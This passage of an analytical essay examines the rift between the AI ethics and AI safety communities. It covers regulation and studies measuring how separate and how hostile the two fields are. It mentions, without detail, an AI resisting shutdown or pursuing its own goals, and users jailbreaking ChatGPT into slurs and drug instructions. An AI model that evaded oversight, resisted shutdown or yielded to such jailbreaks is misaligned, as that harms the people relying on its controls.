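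| EU AI Act | Bans on social scoring, on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and on emotion recognition at work and school. Strict duties for AI used in hiring, credit, policing and border control. | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and loss of human control. |

Buolamwini complained that minimising existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". When the American order appeared later that month, she called it "quite comprehensive". Other critics said it would be hard to enforce or paid too little attention to training data, but few complained that it had left out present harms.

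The history of the European law is better evidence because it shows what the law contained before the warnings. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the first draft already had strict rules for hiring and policing software. Legislators later added the duties for powerful general models. In the same negotiations, they added the bans on face scraping and emotion recognition and required public bodies to assess how high-risk systems would affect people's rights. The protections against present harms grew alongside the new rules on catastrophe. The Act's preamble lists discrimination among the systemic risks, so one set of tests can cover both kinds of harm.

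The warnings may have helped advance the EU's AI Act. After the pause letter, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own letter calling for rules on very powerful AI, although they were sceptical about extinction. Where the final text weakened a protection, the reason was usually more ordinary than talk of extinction. Governments, for example, won exceptions to the ban on live face recognition because they wanted their police to use it.

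A list of provisions cannot show how well officials enforce them. If an agency's few engineers spend a year testing models for bioweapons, they will not be free to audit welfare software. The American order also did not last long enough to settle the matter, because the Trump administration opposed both its rules on discrimination and its rules on catastrophe. After the 2024 election, the administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, *Regulating AI*, 2026).

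The British summit of November 2023 fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national laws were better suited to dealing with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes and laws are in fact dealing with them.

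### Whether the rules suit large companies

The third version also holds that large companies benefit from the fear of extinction. The editors of *Nature* thought this fear attracted investment. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Investors saw that people wanted the product, and both the investment and the fear of extinction followed.

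In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, which is evidence against the claim that such rules suit large developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, and signed several bills against deepfakes.

Large companies have also used the distraction claim. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta was building some of the most powerful models in the world and had an obvious interest in turning regulators' attention elsewhere. Executives can invoke either extinction risk or present harms, depending on which rules they want to avoid.

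Companies can dominate a discussion of AI even when nobody mentions extinction. Migineishvili and colleagues studied reports by AI committees in 18 American states and found that none discussed an AI system pursuing its own goals against human interests. Yet in New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed the committee came from industry, and only three represented civic groups. Labour organisations and community groups were scarce in other states too. The reports treated AI as inevitable and devoted more space to its benefits than its risks, and only about one in six discussed the concentration of power.

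Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about tobacco and energy executives, who gained influence over policy while playing down the dangers of their products. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. In places they answer an untested claim about causes with an untested alternative. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to stop a system escaping control. Some people in AI safety have wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, because a race between fewer companies is easier to slow, but that would leave customers and workers with even less power over those companies.

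### The reverse charge

People in AI safety could likewise complain that talk of bias draws attention from the risk of extinction, and there is some evidence for this in the state reports. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 61 percent of the reports discussed discrimination or toxic content, compared with 70 percent of a set of research papers on AI risk. The risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals appeared in 48 percent of the papers and in none of the reports.

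This neglect is not evidence that attention to bias displaced attention to safety. A committee unaware of biased hiring software might have written more about precision farming rather than safety, since several reports described the benefits of precision farming without mentioning any risks. In the survey of 82 people, those who answered questions about bias first were no less worried about safety, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

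Newsom's veto is a better example. He objected that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove just as disruptive. Someone who audits welfare software could have made the same argument, and here it helped justify rejecting a law against catastrophe. But he also cited the burden on companies, and nobody can tell whether he would have signed the bill without the objection about smaller models. If this evidence is too weak to blame the AI ethics community, evidence against the AI safety community should have to meet the same standard.

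### Gebru's version in 2026

Critics were still making this claim in the autumn of 2026. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote that those who present a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms, was more specific in an interview with Amy Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). She said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves so that they could avoid liability under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of its regulators.

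Two days earlier, Musk, Amodei and other executives had joined President Trump at the White House to sign a set of safety standards. The standards were voluntary, as her account would predict. But in the remarks that Goodman's programme broadcast, Trump praised the industry and America's lead in it, and did not mention extinction. A president who wants to stay ahead of other countries has a reason to regulate AI companies lightly whether or not anyone fears extinction.

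In November Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the "coded message" behind the warnings was that AI would bring utopia if the right people controlled it and an apocalypse if they did not. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had amplified this message because they wanted defence contracts and were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. An explanation that fits both a share sale and its cancellation is hard to test, though these were spoken remarks and companies do change their plans.

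Her point about liability does not depend on anyone's motive. If a chatbot harms a child, the parent can already sue under ordinary law, and a special regime for superintelligence would not help. It could even do damage if a company offered to test its models for catastrophic risks in return for protection from such lawsuits. That bargain would most clearly confirm the political version of the distraction claim. Neither the executive order nor the AI Act contains one, so this version fails as a general account of what lawmakers did in 2023 and 2024. It still serves as a warning about particular deals, and readers can check it against what each company asks for in exchange for its promises.

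## How separate and how hostile the two communities are, by measurement

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, took a year's leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. That November he told an audience in Austin that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström (2024) quotes the remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and calls it overly pointed, but thinks it holds more truth than one might wish.

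The joke works only if the two groups ought to be on the same side. Emily Bender denied this when she called people who warn of extinction "not natural allies". If she is right, the two communities did not split from a common one, and their separation needs no special explanation.

Aaronson had just joined one community and Bender was a leading member of the other, so neither was neutral. Two research teams have since tried to measure the divide. The first examined who writes papers with whom, and the second counted how often papers attack the other field.

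### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, including FAccT, AIES and the largest machine-learning meetings. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers whose main topic was something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

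Their main measure was homophily, the share of links in a network that join people of the same kind. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on AI safety, and each pair has written a paper together, which makes three links. Dev, Esther and Femi work on AI ethics, and Esther has written one paper with Dev and another with Femi, which makes two more. Carla and Dev have also written a paper together. Five of the six links stay within a field, so homophily is 83 percent.

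The share of links that stay inside a field is lower for each field separately than for the two combined. Three of the four links involving a safety researcher stay inside safety (75 percent), and two of the three involving an ethics researcher stay inside ethics (67 percent). The link between Carla and Dev counts once in the total but lowers the figure for both fields.

Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection. They found that 83.1 percent of links joined two authors in the same field, compared with the roughly half expected if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. Of the links that included a safety author, 73.5 percent joined two safety authors. The equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2 percent.

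The method exaggerates the separation, however. Papers counted as safety if they used only safety terms, ethics if they used only ethics terms, and mixed if they used both. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people look more alike than they were before. For example, if Dev had written only ethics papers and then wrote a safety paper with Carla, Dev would become a mixed author. A purely safety author can never be linked to a purely ethics author, because their joint paper would change the label of at least one of them.

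By this standard, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors were mixed, 27 percent were purely safety and 22 percent were purely ethics. But the three homophily figures are consistent with counting only two groups, with about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned the mixed authors to one side or the other. They write that more than four out of five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which is hard to reconcile with a network where half the authors are mixed.

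The 51 percent counted as mixed could include people who were not trying to bridge the two communities. The safety terms included "testing", "validation" and "human feedback", and the ethics terms included "copyright" and "misinformation". Someone who wrote about racial bias in a cancer-screening tool and mentioned its validation could count as mixed without having thought about AGI. When Roytburg and Miller tried the terms on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the false positive rate was 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. They therefore added the language model to remove irrelevant papers, but the labels on the remaining ones still came from the word lists.

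The model's instructions also defined safety broadly, giving as one example a paper on making language models less likely to generate harmful content. An engineer could write that paper because her employer wanted a less offensive chatbot. Part of the gap in the network may therefore be between people who build systems and people who study society, two groups that would probably publish separately even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

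### How far apart they are

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between people in different fields. In the example, every such chain runs through Carla and Dev. In the real network, the best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. (The paper's abstract credits 5 percent of papers with most of the bridging, but the detailed results count authors.)

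Contact between the fields may be less fragile than this concentration suggests. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 percent still lay on 86.4 percent of the paths, so nearly all of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. Those people do seem to bridge the fields more than most, since homophily rose to 90.7 percent after Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors.

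The next table shows the percentage of pairs connected by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps. Ana and Dev, for instance, are two steps apart.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

Within three steps, authors are more likely to reach someone in their own field than someone in the other. Within five steps, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Safety researchers form a tight cluster and ethics researchers a looser one. The study compares mixed pairs with an average of the two kinds of same-field pairs, which hides how scattered ethics researchers are. There is still a divide at five steps, because 16.9 percent of mixed pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 percent expected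 if the field labels were random. By seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the same-field average is too small to distinguish from chance.

The study doesn't compare the two communities with other neighbouring fields, which would help most in judging the 83.1 percent. Heart surgeons seldom write papers with dermatologists, for example, and nobody takes that as a sign of hostility.

### How often papers attack the other field

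Attacks are better evidence of hostility than separation, which can come from ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for attacks in 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. About half came from AIES and FAccT, which they treated as the ethics field. The rest came from an earlier collection of safety papers, from 35 laboratories and research groups, and from individual researchers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh works partly for Google DeepMind, one of the 35 laboratories and groups.

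They used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement measured how directly the paper dealt with the other field's positions. A paper that never mentioned them got a 1, one that cited them in passing got a 2, and one that made them its central topic got a 4. Integration measured how far the paper brought the two fields' concerns together. A paper that treated the other field only as an opponent got a 1, and one that developed a joint method or proposal got a 4. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

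| Type | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online. Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the rest. Open confrontation accounts for less than 1 percent, with 26 papers from ethics (1.48 percent of ethics papers) and six from safety (0.34 percent of safety papers). One kind of confrontational argument is that fears of losing control are based on an overestimate of how well AI systems work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also appear to cite the TESCREAL paper as an example of confrontation, although it was published in a journal, not at either conference.

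Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but any paper with two low scores counts as disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. A researcher who tests whether a lending program treats women fairly, for example, has no reason to discuss a machine that resists being switched off. The 95.4 percent figure shows that most research goes on without the quarrel, but not that researchers are shunning each other.

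Confrontation is more common among papers that mention the other field, but still unusual, at 5.5 percent in ethics and 0.9 percent in safety. Safety papers mention ethics, usually in passing, more often than ethics papers mention safety. They are also nearly twice as likely to try to bridge the two fields, at 2.14 percent against 1.19 percent.

### Whether the language model judged well

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement chance would produce. Suppose two people sort 100 papers, and each calls 90 of them peaceful and ten hostile. They would agree on about 82 papers even if they sorted at random. If they actually agree on 91, they have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance, so kappa is 0.5. (Roytburg and Miller also report a kappa, of 0.925, for their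 checks on 120 papers. That figure is 111 divided by 120, which is plain agreement and much easier to score well on.)

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh initially got a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Because the model's reasons influenced the later scores, the first pair of figures is a better guide to how well two independent readers would agree.

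The researchers checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three smaller groups, but only 100 of the thousands it had classified as disengaged. If one in every hundred of those thousands was actually confrontational, the check would probably have found only one, and the true total would be about twice the 32 counted, so confrontation would still be rare.

The difference between the fields may partly reflect the kinds of papers each publishes. FAccT and AIES accept social criticism and legal argument, while much of the safety collection is technical, and a paper on how a robot explores a maze has little room for polemic. Robustness, which includes keeping a system reliable when someone tries to trick it, was the subject of 20 percent of the disengaged papers and none of the 32 confrontational ones. The count also puts some people in the wrong field, because it treats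 every AIES paper as ethics even though the conference's first meeting included sessions on superhuman intelligence and value alignment.

When researchers in the two fields engage with each other, they often argue about how to teach machines what people value. Reward modelling, which trains a system on people's preferences, was a topic in about 10 percent of disengaged papers, 25 percent of bridging papers and 38 percent of confrontational ones. The two sides can argue about it because they are looking at the same system. Engineers want the system to follow human values, while critics ask whose values those are and whether anyone can add up the preferences of people who disagree.

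A second language model coded the positions that the 163 engaged or integrating papers took on particular risks and remedies. It recorded 1,254 positions, of which 71 percent were endorsements and 26 percent were qualified. Only about 17, or 1.4 percent, rejected the risk or remedy, which is surprisingly few given that 32 of the papers were classed as radical confrontation. Either those papers were less confrontational than that label suggests, or the model coded too few positions as rejections. Nobody checked this coding against independent human judgment.

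### What the papers leave out

Conference papers are a poor measure of hostility because reviewers usually make authors remove contemptuous remarks. The best-known attacks appeared in newspapers, magazines and interviews, and many more appeared on Twitter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the papers they studied may not reflect social media or forums such as LessWrong. Both studies count only papers, so they would miss the hostility of a researcher who was courteous in print but insulted the other field online. They would also miss most of the donors, campaigners and officials who took part.

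Neither study has a baseline from before the quarrel. The papers Roytburg and Miller studied begin in 2020, four years after Kate Crawford's article in the New York Times. The ethics papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied begin in 2018, but their figures for confrontation combine all the years. So nobody can tell from either study whether the two communities drifted apart or had always published separately. Aaronson's joke and Bender's objection differ on this point.

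### Which side attacks more

Häggström concluded that demands for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although before he began his essay he had expected to find the two communities accusing each other equally. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about ethics researchers' work, only about being told to stop talking about extinction. The exceptions he found on the safety side were an occasional snide remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky and comparisons like Geoffrey Hinton's, which ranked extinction above bias.

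The count of 26 confrontational papers to six supports Häggström's view. But he writes that his heart is on the safety side, so he was probably hearing from friends. A lack of attacks also doesn't prove respect. People who have ministers' attention don't need to ask anyone else to be quiet, and they can dismiss another field by never reading it. LessWrong was almost silent when Google dismissed Gebru, and anyone counting hostile remarks there would have found little sign of hostility.

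In an August 2023 interview with Rolling Stone, Hinton said that machines much more intelligent than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He added that bias and discrimination were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres quoted the first part in the TESCREAL paper and cut the second, in which Hinton agreed with them.

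Häggström's own explanation of the conflict is less fair. He suggests that AI ethics researchers may have joked about the *Terminator* films so often that they came to believe the danger was silly. He also suggests that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. He admits this is speculation, but justifies it by saying that ethics researchers rarely give good arguments against extinction risk. But Bender had given a reason in her argument about language models and meaning. Its main prediction turned out to be wrong, but a reader could test it without knowing her politics. Häggström himself dislikes the TESCREAL paper for explaining its opponents' views by their ideology.

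His third suggestion, more critical of his own side, is that longtermist arguments put people off. He used to make these arguments and still thinks they are valid, but he now prefers to stress the danger to people alive today.

### How the separation renews itself

Two groups can stay apart for a long time without disliking each other if their newcomers learn from different people. In a 2024 ethnography, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues described how this happens in AI safety. They imagine a computer science student interested in the ethical consequences of AI who joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*. She follows debates on its members' online forums and chooses a career based on what she learns there. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time.

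Ahmed's team identified four activities that hold the AI safety community together: forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Each leads to the others. A forecast that AGI is close gives a student a reason to change careers, and a prize can pay for her first paper, which she posts on a forum where people who share the forecast will read it. She does all this without rejecting AI ethics, though she may never meet anyone who works in it. Ahmed's team found the community still thriving after the FTX Future Fund collapsed.

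Safety researchers' publishing habits add to the separation. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Some also think the conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world".

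Many safety researchers post on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a newcomer has to earn the trust of existing members, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. Safety researchers who publish only on these sites do not appear in Roytburg and Miller's network, and are probably more cut off from AI ethics than those who do.

The habit is a problem even for people who care only about safety. Researchers in language processing complained to *Transformer* that newcomers studying the inner workings of models kept reinventing existing methods because they did not engage with mainstream academic venues. *Transformer* gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, so the criticism appeared in an outlet with close ties to the field.

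AI ethics has its own conferences, institutes and foundations, and a student could go through all of them without meeting a safety researcher. But Ahmed's team studied only the safety community, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say there is little equivalent work on AI ethics. So there is good evidence that AI safety is insular, but the evidence that it is more insular than AI ethics is mostly its tighter cluster in Roytburg and Miller's network.

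### How many camps there are

Both measurement studies sorted papers into safety and ethics before counting anything, so neither could have found more than two groups. Bristow and colleagues argue that the idea of two camps is false and harmful. They borrow the concept of "sorting" from political science. In a sorted society, a person's opinion on one subject predicts their opinion on most others, so few people hold a mixture of views and each side knows the other mainly as a stereotype.

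Suppose an auditor of welfare software privately thinks that extinction deserves some attention but keeps quiet because she believes all her colleagues disagree. Any colleagues who secretly agree with her keep quiet for the same reason. Bristow and colleagues want such people to become "surprising validators", who say openly when the other side is right. They also recommend assigning different concerns to different teams within one institution, including a wide range of people in joint projects, consulting the public, and testing disputed claims. Researchers have since tested the distraction claim and found little support for it, but critics were still making it in 2026, so evidence alone may not settle the dispute.

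Opinions vary along a range, as those who object to the idea of two camps say. Shiri Dori-Hacohen's work belongs to both fields, and many people signed the pause letter for reasons other than extinction. But a quarrel can still have two sides, because most people in it must decide whether to sign a letter or whose conference to attend, and those who attacked each other in 2023 seldom had trouble identifying their opponents.

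Other observers count more than two sides. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguishes people worried about distant dangers, people worried about present ones, and people with business and national-security motives. Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad* lists accelerationists, "safetyists" and sceptics, who often "speak past one another". In an interview by Qureshi (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun added "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres. McQue's guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), also describes a range of competing voices, and its illustration puts Gebru and Hinton beside Dario Amodei, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, David Sacks and the right-wing strategist Steve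 Bannon.

Häggström points out that if accelerationists are counted as a third group, every pair of groups has already appeared on the same side. At a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, the AI ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell argued alongside Yann LeCun, an accelerationist, against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Torres's TESCREAL label covers both AI safety and accelerationism. Häggström wants AI ethics and AI safety to unite against the accelerationists, because both groups want companies to proceed with caution.

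He takes his example from the blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways to make it produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent. Alexander wrote that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by it should get on the same side immediately, because the leading companies did not know how to control what they had built.
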